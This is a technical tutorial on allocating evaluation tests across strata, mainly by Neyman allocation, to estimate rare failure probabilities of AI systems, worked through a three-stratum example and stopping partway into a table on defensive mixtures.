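# Allocating evaluation samples across strata to estimate rare failure probabilities

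## Strata, weights and the cost of measuring a rare failure

Stratified sampling is a way of estimating a property of a large population from a limited number of observations. The sampler divides the population into non-overlapping groups, called strata, draws a separate sample from each, and combines the results, weighting each by the size of its stratum. Survey statisticians use it to study voters and households. Engineers use it to estimate how often circuits, software or language models fail. In their case, the population is everything users might ask of the system, and an observation is one test, which the system either passes or fails.

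An evaluator with a fixed budget has to decide how many tests to run in each stratum. In ordinary surveys this decision often matters less, and Junker (2012) suggests in the course notes *Stratified Sampling Examples* that sampling each group in proportion to its size already brings most of the benefit. Rare failures are harder because nearly every test succeeds and the few failures may be in categories that users seldom visit. A severe failure that is rare per query can still become practically significant at deployment scale, as Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) point out in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*.

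### Definitions and a running example

Let the strata carry the numbers h = 1, 2, …, H. The deployment weight W_h is the share of real use that falls in stratum h, and the weights sum to one. The stratum failure rate p_h is the probability that a random test from stratum h ends in failure, where "random" means that the input comes up as often in testing as it does among real inputs of that stratum. The overall failure rate is then

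p = Σ W_h p_h,

the probability that a randomly chosen real use fails.

The following invented example recurs throughout, and its figures follow from the definitions alone. An AI assistant's workload has three strata: ordinary use, tasks in which it uses tools, and a rare sensitive category.

| Stratum | Weight W_h | Failure rate p_h | Contribution W_h p_h | Share of all failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
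| Ordinary use | 0.90 | 0.00001 | 0.000009 | 7.6% |
| Tool use | 0.09 | 0.0001 | 0.000009 | 7.6% |
| Rare sensitive category | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 84.7% |
| All use | 1.00 | | 0.000118 | 100% |

The overall rate is 1.18 × 10⁻⁴, or about one failure in 8,500 uses. At a million uses a day, that makes 118 failures, 100 of them from the 10,000 sensitive requests, so 1% of use produces 85% of the failures. Such concentration is plausible. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) found arithmetic templates in which a single value of one parameter accounted for more than 80% of a language model's errors.

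### The weighted estimate

Suppose the evaluator runs n_h tests in stratum h, out of n in all, and a fraction p̂_h of them fail. The stratified estimator weights each fraction by real use:

p̂ = Σ W_h p̂_h.

Its variance is

Var(p̂) = Σ W_h² p_h (1 − p_h) / n_h.

The second formula takes three steps. A single pass-or-fail test has variance p_h(1 − p_h). Averaging n_h independent tests divides this by n_h, and multiplying the average by the constant W_h multiplies the variance by W_h². The strata are sampled independently, so their variances add. Junker derives the same result for a finite population sampled without replacement, where each term also carries a factor 1 − n_h/N_h, with N_h the size of the stratum. When the supply of test inputs is practically endless, that factor is effectively one. The estimator is standard; *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (2026), a replication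 study on language models for code, applies it with several ways of forming the strata and choosing the tests.

The evaluator can use uneven sample sizes n_h without biasing the estimate, though they change its variance. The expected value of p̂_h is p_h however many tests the stratum gets, so the expected value of the weighted sum is Σ W_h p_h = p. Each failure in stratum h adds W_h/n_h to the estimate, compared with 1/n in an unweighted count. If a stratum gets ten times its natural share of tests, each of its failures therefore counts a tenth as much. Owen (2018), in the lecture series *Monte Carlo*, gives the general form of this correction, which multiplies each observation by its probability in the real distribution divided by its probability in the sampling distribution. The correction works only if the sampler doesn't skip any region where failures can occur, because a stratum with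 no tests has no p̂_h to weight.

Proportional allocation divides tests among the strata according to their deployment weights. In the running example, 100,000 tests are split into 90,000 for ordinary use, 9,000 for tool use and 1,000 for the sensitive category. The expected numbers of failures are 0.9, 0.9 and 10, respectively. The standard error of the estimated overall failure rate is 3.4 × 10⁻⁵, which is 29% of the true rate.

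Splitting the same budget into equal thirds changes the expected failures to 0.33, 3.3 and 333. Simply counting them would give a failure rate of 0.34%, nearly thirty times too high. With the weights restored, the estimate is unbiased, and even this crude split halves the standard error, to 1.7 × 10⁻⁵, or 15% of the true rate. But "unbiased" describes the average over many repetitions, and an evaluator usually runs the evaluation only once. In a single evaluation, each failure in ordinary use adds 2.7 × 10⁻⁵ to the estimate, almost a quarter of the true rate, while about 72% of such evaluations find no ordinary failures, so that stratum contributes zero.

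When failures are this rare, stratifying with proportional allocation barely lowers the variance, so any substantial reduction has to come from an uneven allocation. Compared with a simple random sample of the same size, the proportional split lowers the variance by less than 1%. In Junker's classroom example, three equal-sized urns hold 10%, 50% and 90% yellow balls, and drawing equal samples from each cuts the variance to about 62% of the simple random figure. Proportional stratification removes only the part of the variance that comes from differences between strata, Σ W_h (p_h − p)². That part is large for the urns, but in the running example it is about 10⁻⁶ out of a total of 1.18 × 10⁻⁴ per test, because the differences between small failure rates are small and squaring makes them smaller still.

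### What rarity costs

The measure of accuracy for a rare failure estimate is relative error, the standard error divided by the quantity being estimated. Absolute error can make a useless estimate look accurate. L'Ecuyer, in slides on network reliability, compares direct counting with a "trivial estimator" that always returns zero. If the true probability is u, the trivial estimator has a mean squared error of u², which is only 10⁻²⁰ when u is 10⁻¹⁰. Direct counting from n runs has a mean squared error of about u/n, so it beats the trivial estimator only when n exceeds 1/u. In the running example, that takes about 8,500 tests.

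For a simple random sample of real use, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). Dividing by p gives a relative error of about 1/√(np) when p is small. To reach a relative error e, then, the evaluator needs

n ≈ 1/(p e²).

Estimating a failure probability of p = 10⁻⁴ with a relative error of 10% takes n = 1,000,000 samples. The expected number of failures is np, and a relative error of e requires about 1/e² failures, however rare they are. That is 100 failures for 10% and 10,000 for 1%. Each tenfold drop in the failure rate therefore requires ten times as many samples. Owen does the same calculation for a probability of 10⁻⁹, where a relative error of 10% takes 10¹¹ samples.

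Kim and colleagues, writing in May 2026, do the calculation for "five-nines" reliability, meaning a system that succeeds 99.999% of the time and so has a failure rate of 10⁻⁵. A standard error of 10⁻⁶, again 10% of the rate, requires 10⁻⁵/(10⁻⁶)² = 10⁷ runs. Ten million runs of a language model are expensive even when the answers are short, and more so when the model produces long reasoning traces. Kim and colleagues therefore use a sampling distribution concentrated on failure-prone inputs. The running example needs fewer tests, about 850,000 for a 10% relative error.

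Actual budgets can be far smaller. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) uses 1,024 labelled outputs per target. When the experimenters used direct sampling with that budget, they found no failures for most targets.

### When nothing has failed

A sample without failures gives an estimate of zero and, if one plugs that zero into the variance formula, a standard error of zero too. Taken literally this would be perfect knowledge. An upper limit is a more honest report. If the true rate is p, the chance of n independent tests without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = −2.996, and since ln(1 − p) is close to −p for small p, the solution is

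p ≈ 3/n.

When n samples contain no failures, the rule of three gives 3/n as a 95% upper limit on the failure rate, because any higher rate would have produced a sample with no failures less than 5% of the time. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons reporting operations with zero complications. They credit the formula to Hanley and give it for n above 30.

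The same reminder applies to tests of AI systems. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that no harmful output in 520 prompts gives an upper limit of 0.57% on the failure rate, or roughly one in 174. The paper also calculates that a model that fails once in a thousand prompts would have a 73% chance of passing all 313 prompts in StrongREJECT, a public test suite. Reducing that chance below 5% takes about 3,000 prompts, but the largest suite reviewed had 2,100.

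In the running example, 10,000 tests drawn in the proportions of real use have a 31% chance of producing no failures. When that happens, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.0003, about two and a half times the true rate. This limit is correct but rather uninformative. It also applies only to a single sample from a single population. Combining clean results from several strata, each with its own weight and sample size, is a separate problem covered later.

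### What the formulas take for granted

All of this assumes the evaluator knows the deployment weights. If the sensitive category is really 2% of use and ordinary use 89%, the overall rate is 2.18 × 10⁻⁴, 85% higher than before, and no amount of extra testing within the strata would reveal the mistake. A company that runs the system can check its own traffic. OpenAI describes a technique called Deployment Simulation, which takes recent conversations, replaces the older model's answer with one from a candidate model, and counts the undesired behaviour. The accompanying paper, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, reports that the simulation had a lower error than the previous production figures in 8 of 11 cases where a category's production frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

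Outsiders have to use public data, which may be out of date. OpenAI tested this too, with roughly 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection. It used recent production traffic as the baseline because older conversations may not produce the same failures at the same rates. From here on, we assume the weights are known, which is generous.

The next assumption is independence, which repeated runs easily violate. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) reports a rule that an AI agent never violated in 456 runs. If the runs were independent, the 95% upper limit would be 0.66%. But the runs covered only 114 tasks, and runs of the same task tend to succeed or fail together. If each task counts as one test, the limit is 2.6%, four times as high. Near-copies of one prompt cause the same problem, because n in the formulas is the number of independent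 tests, which can be much smaller than the number of rows in the log.

Finally, the evaluator must recognise a failure. The same paper describes an agent that followed the rule "check usage before refuelling" but then refuelled even though its own reading indicated that it shouldn't. A test that checked only for compliance with the rule's wording would have missed this failure.

Automated judges both miss failures and raise false alarms, and at low failure rates the false alarms can outnumber the real failures. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) shows that the relative bias from false alarms grows as f/θ, where f is the labeller's false-positive rate and θ is the true rate. When both are 0.1%, about half of the flagged items are false alarms. In the running example, about nine in ten flags from a judge with the same f would be false.

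Missed failures are harder to notice. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studies a judge that caught only about a fifth of the failure patterns in conversations with a transaction agent. It concludes that when such a judge reports a rate of zero, nobody can bound the true rate without independent human labels. If human labels showed that a judge catches one failure in five, the rule of three's upper bound would rise from 3/n to 15/n, because the judge would count only a fifth of the failures.

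### Different goals for the same budget

The best split still depends on what the evaluator wants to know. The obvious goal is to estimate the overall failure rate with the smallest relative error the budget allows, but an evaluator may instead need a usable estimate for one particular stratum. Junker gives the example of a campus survey on sports facilities, where the surveyor most wants to hear from student athletes but proportional sampling reaches only a few of them.

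If tests return a severity score instead of a pass or a fail, the quantity of interest may be an extreme quantile, the level that the score exceeds with some very small stated probability. *Rare event simulation for electronic circuit design* (Jonsson and Lelong, 2021) covers both failure probabilities and extreme quantiles. Allowing 100 defective memory cells across a million chips of a million bits each means a failure probability of 10⁻¹⁰. A designer may ask either how likely a circuit is to miss its specification or what signal delay corresponds to that probability.

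An evaluator who expects to see no failures will want the lowest upper limit on the failure probability that such a result can support. Some evaluators don't need a rate and instead want to find failures so that someone can fix them, or to learn which category is the worst. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) studies a version of this problem, in which the evaluator chooses which prompts that have not yet failed should get more runs, without first estimating a failure probability for each.

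## Neyman allocation and what rarity does to it

To estimate the overall failure rate as precisely as possible, an evaluator should give each stratum tests in proportion to its weight times its standard deviation. Statisticians call this split Neyman allocation, after Jerzy Neyman. When failures are rare, a stratum's standard deviation is close to the square root of its failure rate, so its share of the tests should be roughly proportional to its weight times that square root.

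### The optimal split

Let s_h be the standard deviation of a single test result within stratum h. The variance of the weighted estimate is then Σ W_h² s_h² / n_h, and the task is to choose the n_h, which must add up to n, so that this sum is as small as possible. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality solves it in one step. For any numbers x_h and y_h,

(Σ x_h y_h)² ≤ (Σ x_h²)(Σ y_h²),

with equality only when the x_h are proportional to the y_h. Take x_h = W_h s_h/√n_h and y_h = √n_h. The product x_h y_h is W_h s_h, the sum of the x_h² is the variance, and the sum of the y_h² is n. Dividing by n gives

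Var(p̂) ≥ (Σ W_h s_h)² / n.

The right-hand side doesn't contain the n_h, so no split can do better. Equality requires W_h s_h/√n_h to be proportional to √n_h, which means that n_h is proportional to W_h s_h:

n_h = n W_h s_h / Σ W_k s_k.

Jourdain and Etoré (2014), in *Adaptive optimal allocation in stratified sampling methods*, use essentially this argument for computer simulations in general. Substituting the optimal n_h into the variance shows that each stratum's share of the remaining variance equals its share of the tests. At the optimum, apart from rounding, one more test lowers the variance by the same amount whichever stratum it goes to, because otherwise moving a test from one stratum to another would improve the estimate.

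Neyman (1934), in *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method*, reached the result while working on a survey of the Polish working class. He argued that if workers make up 60% of the people in one stratum and 5% in another, it would be unreasonable to sample the same percentage of districts from both. He also warned against dropping the second stratum, because it may be large enough to contain as many workers as the first. In the running example, ordinary use likewise fails less often than tool use but produces just as many failures.

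The Russian statistician Alexander Tschuprow published the formula before Neyman did, in the journal *Metron* in 1923. Neyman acknowledged this in a 1952 note, after a colleague in Iowa pointed it out. Fienberg and Tanur (1996) reprint the note in *Reconsidering the Fundamental Contributions of Fisher and Neyman on Experimentation and Sampling*. They also found the result in Tschuprow's papers, though they say they had to search for it. In *Reconsidering Neyman on Experimentation and Sampling*, Fienberg and Tanur (1995) suggest that Neyman had more influence because he gave survey-takers a recipe, while Tschuprow's papers were abstract and remote from applications. Some papers now use the name "Tchuprov-Neyman allocation", including *Optimality of the recursive Neyman allocation* (2021). The idea may be older still, since Kadane, in *Optimal Dynamic Sample Allocation Among Strata*, cites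 historical work that traces it to Gram in 1883.

### When tests differ in cost

Some tests cost more than others. A script can check an answer to an everyday question, while a sensitive one may need an expert. If a test in stratum h costs c_h and the evaluator has a total of C to spend, the constraint becomes Σ c_h n_h = C. The same inequality, with y_h = √(c_h n_h) and x_h as before, gives

n_h proportional to W_h s_h / √c_h, with minimum variance (Σ W_h s_h √c_h)² / C.

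*Neyman Allocation, only exact* (2020), a statistics blog post, omits the square root and divides by c_h itself, but Kadane's derivation divides by √c_h. Dividing by c_h undersamples expensive strata, while ignoring costs altogether oversamples them. Both give the same variance, (Σ W_h s_h)(Σ W_h s_h c_h)/C.

Suppose that a sensitive test in the running example costs 25 times as much as any other. The best plan then gives the sensitive category about 5% of the tests, down from 21% at equal costs, but those tests use 57% of the budget. This plan divides the category's equal-cost weight by 5, the square root of the cost ratio. Dividing by 25 instead would raise the variance by 78% for the same budget.

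### The square-root rule for rare failures

A pass-or-fail test has standard deviation s_h = √(p_h(1 − p_h)). When p_h is small, 1 − p_h is nearly one and s_h is close to √p_h, so the rule becomes

n_h proportional to W_h √p_h.

A stratum's sampling rate, meaning its number of tests divided by its share of real use, therefore grows only with the square root of its failure rate. A stratum that fails 10,000 times as often as another gets 100 times the sampling rate.

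The square root keeps the allocation from putting too few or too many tests in failure-prone strata. Extra tests in such a stratum are valuable because its results vary more. But as the stratum gets more tests, each failure changes the estimate less, and each new test adds less precision than the one before. Meanwhile, if a large, safe stratum gets few tests, a single failure there can shift the overall estimate a lot.

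Engineers have long studied weighted sums of failure proportions. *Estimation of a Convex Combination of Proportions* (Crow, 1972), a report for the US Army with missile testing among its keywords, covers counterparts of simple random, proportional and optimum sampling. Neyman allocation also applies to severity scores when the evaluator fixes a threshold and estimates how often the score exceeds it. Jonsson and Lelong write circuit failure this way, as a variable that equals one when a measured quantity reaches a specified bound and zero otherwise. Finding the threshold for a given probability is a different problem, discussed later.

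Neyman allocation helps much less with moderate proportions, because the standard deviation √(p(1 − p)) changes little when p is near the middle of its range. It is 0.4 at p = 0.2 and 0.5 at p = 0.5. Junker's three urns, with 10%, 50% and 90% yellow balls, have standard deviations of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.3. If the urns are large, the optimal split lowers the variance by only about 6% compared with equal samples, which are also the proportional split when the urns are the same size. Failure rates spread over several powers of ten have standard deviations that differ far more.

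### The running example

The three strata have these values:

| Stratum | W_h | s_h | W_h s_h | Neyman share | Tests relative to weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use | 0.90 | 0.00316 | 0.002846 | 60.0% | 0.67 |
| Tool use | 0.09 | 0.0100 | 0.000900 | 19.0% | 2.1 |
| Rare sensitive category | 0.01 | 0.0995 | 0.000995 | 21.0% | 21 |
| Sum | 1.00 | | 0.004741 | 100% | |

The sensitive category fails 100 times as often as tool use, so the rule gives it 10 times the sampling rate. It produces 85% of the failures but receives only 21% of the tests, while ordinary use receives 60%.

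The minimum variance is 0.004741²/n, or 2.25 × 10⁻⁵/n. Proportional allocation gives Σ W_h s_h²/n = 1.17 × 10⁻⁴/n, which is 5.2 times as much. To find the budget that a relative error of 10% requires, set the variance equal to (0.1p)², with p = 1.18 × 10⁻⁴, and solve for n:

| Split | Ordinary / tool / sensitive | Variance relative to the optimum | Tests for 10% relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
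| Proportional | 90% / 9% / 1% | 5.2 | 840,000 |
| Equal thirds | 33% / 33% / 33% | 1.32 | 213,000 |
| Neyman | 60% / 19% / 21% | 1 | 161,000 |

About 161,000 tests achieve the precision that would otherwise require 840,000. Splitting the tests equally among the three strata requires no knowledge of the failure rates and comes within 32% of the optimum. This is partly luck, because it depends on the three products W_h s_h being similar in size. If only two of thirty strata had sizable products, an equal split would waste most of the tests.

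A single evaluation can still miss all the ordinary-use failures. With 161,000 tests, the evaluator expects about 339 failures in the sensitive category, three in tool use and slightly fewer than one in ordinary use. Ordinary use contributes 60% of the variance, yet the evaluator will typically see zero failures or one there. If there are none, which has a 38% chance of happening, the usual formula, with observed rates in place of true ones, omits the ordinary-use term and typically gives a relative error of around 7%. The plan still minimizes the variance, but its computed standard error should be interpreted with care.

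### Where the saving comes from

Stratifying and allocating unevenly are separate steps, and their contributions to the saving are very different. Write s̄ = Σ W_h s_h for the average standard deviation. The variance of a single test drawn at random from all use splits into

p(1 − p) = Σ W_h (p_h − p)² + Σ W_h (s_h − s̄)² + s̄².

Proportional stratification removes only the first term. Neyman allocation also removes the second, which comes from differences between the strata's standard deviations. The remaining term, s̄², is the minimum that the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality allows. In the running example, the three terms make up 0.8%, 80% and 19% of the total, so nearly all of the gain comes from replacing the proportional split with the Neyman one.

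The bound derived here limits the first term when failures are rare. Let p_max be the highest failure rate in any stratum. Since Σ W_h p_h² is at most p_max Σ W_h p_h = p_max p, the first term is at most p_max p − p². As a fraction of p(1 − p), this is (p_max − p)/(1 − p), which never exceeds p_max. So if the highest stratum failure rate is 1%, proportional stratification can lower the variance by at most 1%.

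The second term has no such ceiling. If ordinary use and tool use never failed, an evaluator who knew this could send every test to the sensitive category and would need 100 times fewer tests than under proportional allocation. Because those two categories do fail at small rates, the reduction is a factor of 5.2 instead.

### The cost of a wrong split

Neyman allocation requires the failure rates that the evaluator is trying to measure. Jonsson and Lelong consider this a drawback of stratification, which they say requires good prior knowledge of the input space. How good that knowledge must be depends on how much a wrong guess worsens the estimate.

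Let a*_h be the optimal share and a_h the share actually used. Substituting W_h s_h = a*_h s̄ into the variance gives s̄²/n times the factor

L = Σ a*_h² / a_h = 1 + Σ (a_h − a*_h)² / a_h.

This loss formula is worked out here in terms of shares. Neyman's paper has an equivalent, in which he splits the variance into three terms. Only one of them depends on the allocation, and it is zero at the optimum. The second form shows that the loss grows with the square of the deviation, so small errors add little variance. If a share should be 20% and is 22%, with the difference taken from a stratum that should have 60%, the variance rises by less than 0.3%. Kadane, citing Cochran's textbook, also notes that the optimum is flat and gives this as the reason rough rounding works well in practice.

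Guesses about failure rates usually miss by factors, so it helps to put the loss in those terms. Suppose the evaluator's guess for stratum h is g_h times the true rate. For small rates, the guessed standard deviation is then off by c_h = √g_h, the shares come out proportional to a*_h c_h, and

L = (Σ a*_h c_h)(Σ a*_h / c_h).

If all the guesses are wrong by the same factor, the factor cancels and does no harm, so the evaluator needs to know only how the strata compare with one another. The formula also gives the same value when every c_h is replaced by 1/c_h, so guessing ten times too high is as harmful as guessing ten times too low.

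A worst case follows as well. Suppose every guess is within a factor g of the truth in either direction, so that all c_h lie between 1/√g and √g. For any such number, (c_h − 1/√g)(√g − c_h) is at least zero, and rearranging gives c_h + 1/c_h ≤ √g + 1/√g. Averaging over strata with weights a*_h shows that the two sums in L add up to at most √g + 1/√g. Two numbers with a given sum have their largest product when they are equal, so

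L ≤ (1 + g)² / (4g).

If the guesses are within a factor of 2, the variance is at most 12.5% above the minimum. The limit is 56% for a factor of 4, and for a factor of 10 the variance can be three times the minimum. These limits assume that the errors conspire, with some strata as far too high as possible and the others as far too low. When only one stratum's guess is wrong, the loss is milder:

L = 1 + a*(1 − a*)(√g + 1/√g − 2).

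In the running example, a guess for the sensitive category that is off by a factor of 4 raises the variance 8% above the minimum. A factor of 10 raises it 25%, and a factor of 100 raises it to 2.3 times the minimum. An evaluator who knows the rates to within an order of magnitude can therefore keep most of the fivefold saving. A guess of zero, however, gives the stratum no tests, so L becomes infinite and the estimate is no longer guaranteed to be unbiased. When failures are rare, early samples often contain none and lead to guesses of zero, which is the main difficulty in learning the rates during sampling.

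Neyman warned that a wrong adjustment can be worse than none, and there is a tempting one that qualifies. Suppose the evaluator sends tests "where the failures are", in proportion to W_h p_h. In the example this puts 85% of the budget into the sensitive category. The variance is then

(1/n) Σ W_h² p_h(1 − p_h) · p/(W_h p_h) = p Σ W_h(1 − p_h)/n = p(1 − p)/n,

exactly the variance of a simple random sample with no strata. The evaluator has used perfect knowledge of the failure rates and gained nothing from it. Proportional allocation neglects the dangerous stratum and this plan neglects the safe ones, with almost equal results. The Neyman share lies between them, since W_h √p_h is the geometric mean of W_h and W_h p_h.

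A cautious evaluator can mix proportional and Neyman allocation. *Optimizing a mixed allocation*, from Statistics Canada, studies compromises between the two, proves that the variance is flat near the best compromise, and mentions an equal mix as the usual choice. In the running example, the equal mix gives the three strata 75%, 14% and 11% of the tests, and its variance is 14% above the minimum. Every stratum keeps at least half of its proportional tests, so the variance can't exceed twice the proportional figure, however wrong the guesses are.

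Mixing also helps when one evaluation has to measure several kinds of failure, because each kind has its own rates and its own best split. Neyman thought one adjusted split could serve several quantities if they were highly correlated, and that surveyors who didn't yet know what they would study should sample proportionally. An AI evaluator who scores the same answers for dangerous advice and for broken tool calls may be closer to the second situation.

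### Whole numbers of tests

The formula usually gives fractions, while tests come in whole numbers. An exact rule avoids the rounding. Start with one test in every stratum, then always add the next test where

W_h² s_h² / [n_h(n_h + 1)]

is largest. This quantity is the drop in variance from one more test, because 1/n_h − 1/(n_h + 1) = 1/[n_h(n_h + 1)].

*TS-Neyman* (Morikawa, Pervin and Kim, 2026) shows that this greedy rule gives the optimal allocation for every budget along the way, even though greedy rules often fail by taking a good step now that blocks a better one later. The final variance equals the variance with one test per stratum minus the drops from all the added tests. Within a stratum, each drop is smaller than the one before, so choosing the largest available drop at every step collects the largest drops overall.

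In the running example, each stratum first gets one test. The next three tests go to ordinary use, the seventh to the sensitive category, the eighth to ordinary use, the ninth to tool use and the tenth to ordinary use. This splits the ten tests 6, 2 and 2, already close to 60%, 19% and 21%.

Wright (2012) noticed that this is the same problem as dividing the 435 seats of the US House of Representatives among the states. The method used for the seats, equal proportions, solves both exactly. It avoids the rounding that Neyman's formula needs, according to the abstract of *A Simple Method of Exact Optimal Sample Allocation under Stratification* (2014). With thousands of tests per stratum, the benefit is tiny. *Neyman Allocation, only exact* recommends the exact method anyway, but says it makes no real difference.

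The order of the tests can matter more than the rounding. When Kadane was planning an audit of a government database, he could guess the relative costs of the strata, but his absolute costs might have been wrong by a factor of 2 or even 5. A fixed plan could have run far over budget or left money unspent. He instead ranked the tests by drop in variance per unit of cost, W_h² s_h²/[c_h n_h(n_h + 1)], and the resulting list is optimal wherever the money runs out. If all the costs, or all the variances, are wrong by the same factor, the order doesn't change. Kadane's condition is that the decision to stop must not depend on the results. An auditor who looks ahead at the next items and stops when they seem unpromising spoils the estimate.

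A stratum may also run out of inputs. Kadane explains that the sampler then takes every input in that stratum and applies the formula again to the other strata. Suppose the evaluator has only 10,000 independent sensitive prompts instead of the 34,000 in the Neyman split. If the remaining tests go to ordinary use and tool use in their usual ratio, the relative error for the same total of 161,000 tests rises from 10% to 11.7%.

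### Precision for the total or for every stratum

The allocation that minimises the variance of the overall estimate also minimises its relative error, because p doesn't depend on how the evaluator allocates the tests.

Asking for the same relative error in every stratum changes the answer completely. The relative error of a single stratum's estimate is √((1 − p_h)/(n_h p_h)), or about 1/√(n_h p_h) for rare failures. To make it equal everywhere, the evaluator must expect the same number of failures in each stratum, which requires

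n_h proportional to 1/p_h.

The deployment weights no longer affect the allocation, and the safest stratum gets the most tests because its failures are the rarest. In the running example, the split is 90.8% for ordinary use, 9.1% for tool use and 0.09% for the sensitive category. Reaching a relative error of 10% in each stratum takes 10 million, 1 million and 10,000 tests respectively, about 11 million in total. These tests estimate the overall rate with a relative error of 8.5%, only slightly better than the 10% that Neyman allocation achieves with 161,000 tests.

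The saving leaves the estimates for some categories imprecise. With those 161,000 tests, the relative error is 5% for the sensitive category, 57% for tool use and just over 100% for ordinary use. An evaluator who publishes a separate failure rate for each category can't rely on the precision of the total, and a comparison between ordinary use and tool use would be nearly worthless.

Equal absolute error across categories requires n_h roughly proportional to p_h. This would put 99% of the tests in the sensitive category, whose 1% failure rate gives it by far the largest standard deviation.

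Few evaluators need equal precision in every stratum. They can run fewer tests by setting a minimum number for each stratum whose own failure probability matters and dividing the rest by Neyman's rule. Estimating the failure probability to within 30% for tool use and to within 10% overall takes about 223,000 tests, of which about 111,000 are in tool use. Estimating it to within 30% for ordinary use would take 1.1 million tests in that stratum alone.

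## Oversampling rare and failure-prone categories

In the running example, Neyman allocation gives the sensitive category 21 times its natural share of the tests. It is tempting to credit this to the category's rarity, since only 1% of requests fall into it, but the real reason is its failure rate. Dividing the Neyman share by the deployment weight gives

a_h / W_h = s_h / s̄,

where s̄ is again the average standard deviation. The stratum's own weight has cancelled. A category that is rare in use but fails no more often than the rest therefore earns no extra tests when the goal is the overall rate.

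Suppose that 1% of all requests are in a minority language. They have been counted in the ordinary-use stratum and, like the rest of it, fail once in 100,000 times. If the evaluator gives them their own stratum, Neyman allocation assigns them 0.67% of the tests, less than their 1% share of use. An evaluator may still want many more tests in that language to publish a separate failure rate for its speakers. Survey statisticians face the same conflict. According to *Methods for oversampling rare subpopulations in social surveys*, when the sampler can tell in advance who belongs to a rare group, the main question is how far to oversample it if the survey must also describe other groups and the whole population. The rest of this section considers only the overall failure rate.

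### What concentration is worth

How much oversampling saves depends on how strongly failures concentrate in a small part of use. Let a category have weight W and produce a share A of all failures. Its failure rate is then Ap/W, and everything else fails at the rate (1 − A)p/(1 − W). For rare failures the standard deviations are close to the square roots of these rates, so

Σ W_h s_h ≈ √p · [√(WA) + √((1 − W)(1 − A))].

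The minimum variance is the square of this, divided by n. Proportional allocation has a variance of about p/n. The ratio of the two, derived here, is the gain:

gain ≈ 1 / [√(WA) + √((1 − W)(1 − A))]².

A gain of 6 means that proportional allocation needs six times as many tests for the same precision. For a category with 1% of use, the formula gives:

| Share of all failures | Failure rate compared with the rest | Neyman share of tests | Gain |
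|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | the same | 1% | 1 |
| 10% | 11 times | 3.2% | 1.05 |
| 50% | 99 times | 9.1% | 1.7 |
| 90% | 891 times | 23% | 6 |
| 99% | 9,801 times | 50% | 25 |
| 100% | no failures elsewhere | 100% | 100 |

Oversampling a category that makes up 1% of use and half of all failures saves only about 40% of the tests, even though the category fails 99 times as often as everything else. The evaluator still has to look for the other half of the failures across the remaining 99% of use. Dropping the first square root from the formula gives an upper limit on the gain of 1/[(1 − W)(1 − A)]. If half of all failures lie outside the category, that limit is about 2, however small the category is. Most of the possible gain comes from capturing the last few percent of failures. Raising the category's share of failures from 99% to 100% multiplies the gain by four.

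With more than two strata, the gain is 1/(Σ √(W_h A_h))², where A_h is the share of failures from stratum h. The running example gives 5.2, as before.

Kalton and Anderson (1986), in *Sampling Rare Populations*, reached the same conclusion for health surveys that estimate how common a rare condition is. They found that oversampling the districts or lists where more people have the condition helps much only if those strata have a high concentration of cases and contain a substantial share of all cases. In their calculations, 5% of the population has the condition. Oversampling a stratum with 5% of the population and half of the cases lowers the variance by only 15%. The reduction is 32% for a stratum with 20% of the population and 80% of the cases, and 75% for one with 25% of the population and every case.

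They also warn that the data behind such plans are usually old. When a rare group has moved since the last census, the oversampled strata usually contain a smaller share of it than planned, which reduces the gain from oversampling. An AI evaluator who chooses strata based on where last year's model failed runs the same risk, especially if the developer has since trained the new model on those failures.

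### Starving the safe stratum

The table may suggest spending nearly everything on the dangerous category. Suppose that an evaluator of the running example gives ordinary use 5% of 100,000 tests and divides the rest between the other two strata in their Neyman ratio. Ordinary use fails once in 100,000 times, so its 5,000 tests show no failure in about 95% of evaluations. When one does appear, it adds

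W_h / n_h = 0.9 / 5,000 = 1.8 × 10⁻⁴

to the estimate, which is more than the true total of 1.18 × 10⁻⁴.

The estimate is still unbiased, but the evaluator cannot tell from a single evaluation how unreliable it is. In the usual case, the evaluator sees about 500 failures in the sensitive category, four or five in tool use and none in ordinary use, and computes a relative error of about 6%. The true relative error is 34%, worse than the 29% under proportional allocation. In one evaluation out of twenty, the estimate is about 2.5 times the true value or more.

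The key ratio is W_h/a_h, the weight of a single failure in stratum h relative to a plain count. Here it is 18 for ordinary use, but it would be 1.5 under Neyman allocation with correct rates.

### The defensive mixture

A simple remedy is to give part of the budget back to proportional allocation. With a*_h for the Neyman shares and λ for a number between 0 and 1, the evaluator uses

a_h = λ W_h + (1 − λ) a*_h.

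The equal mix from the previous section is the case λ = 0.5. Such a mix is called a defensive mixture in importance sampling, which tilts the sampling of individual inputs in the same way. It has two guarantees, each with a one-line proof.

Both terms of the mixture are at least zero, so a_h ≥ λ W_h. Dividing by a_h and λ gives

W_h / a_h ≤ 1/λ.

No failure in any stratum can therefore count for more than 1/λ times its weight in a plain count. For the same reason a_h ≥ (1 − λ) a*_h, and putting this into the variance gives

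Σ W_h² s_h² / (n a_h) ≤ [1/(1 − λ)] · Σ W_h² s_h² / (n a*_h),

which is 1/(1 − λ) times the minimum variance.

With λ = 0.2, each failure counts at most five times as much as in a plain count, whatever the true failure rates are. If the evaluator mixes in the optimal allocation, the variance is at most 25% above the optimum. If the evaluator mixes in a bad guess instead, the limit is 1/(1 − λ) times the variance of that guess. The variance is also at most 1/λ times the variance under proportional allocation, because a_h ≥ λ W_h, and this limit helps when the guess is bad.

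In the running example the price of this insurance is far below the guaranteed maximum. The table compares an evaluator who knows the failure rates with one who wrongly believes that ordinary use never fails:

| λ | Largest possible W_h/a_h | Variance relative to the optimum, correct rates | The same, ordinary use assumed never to fail |
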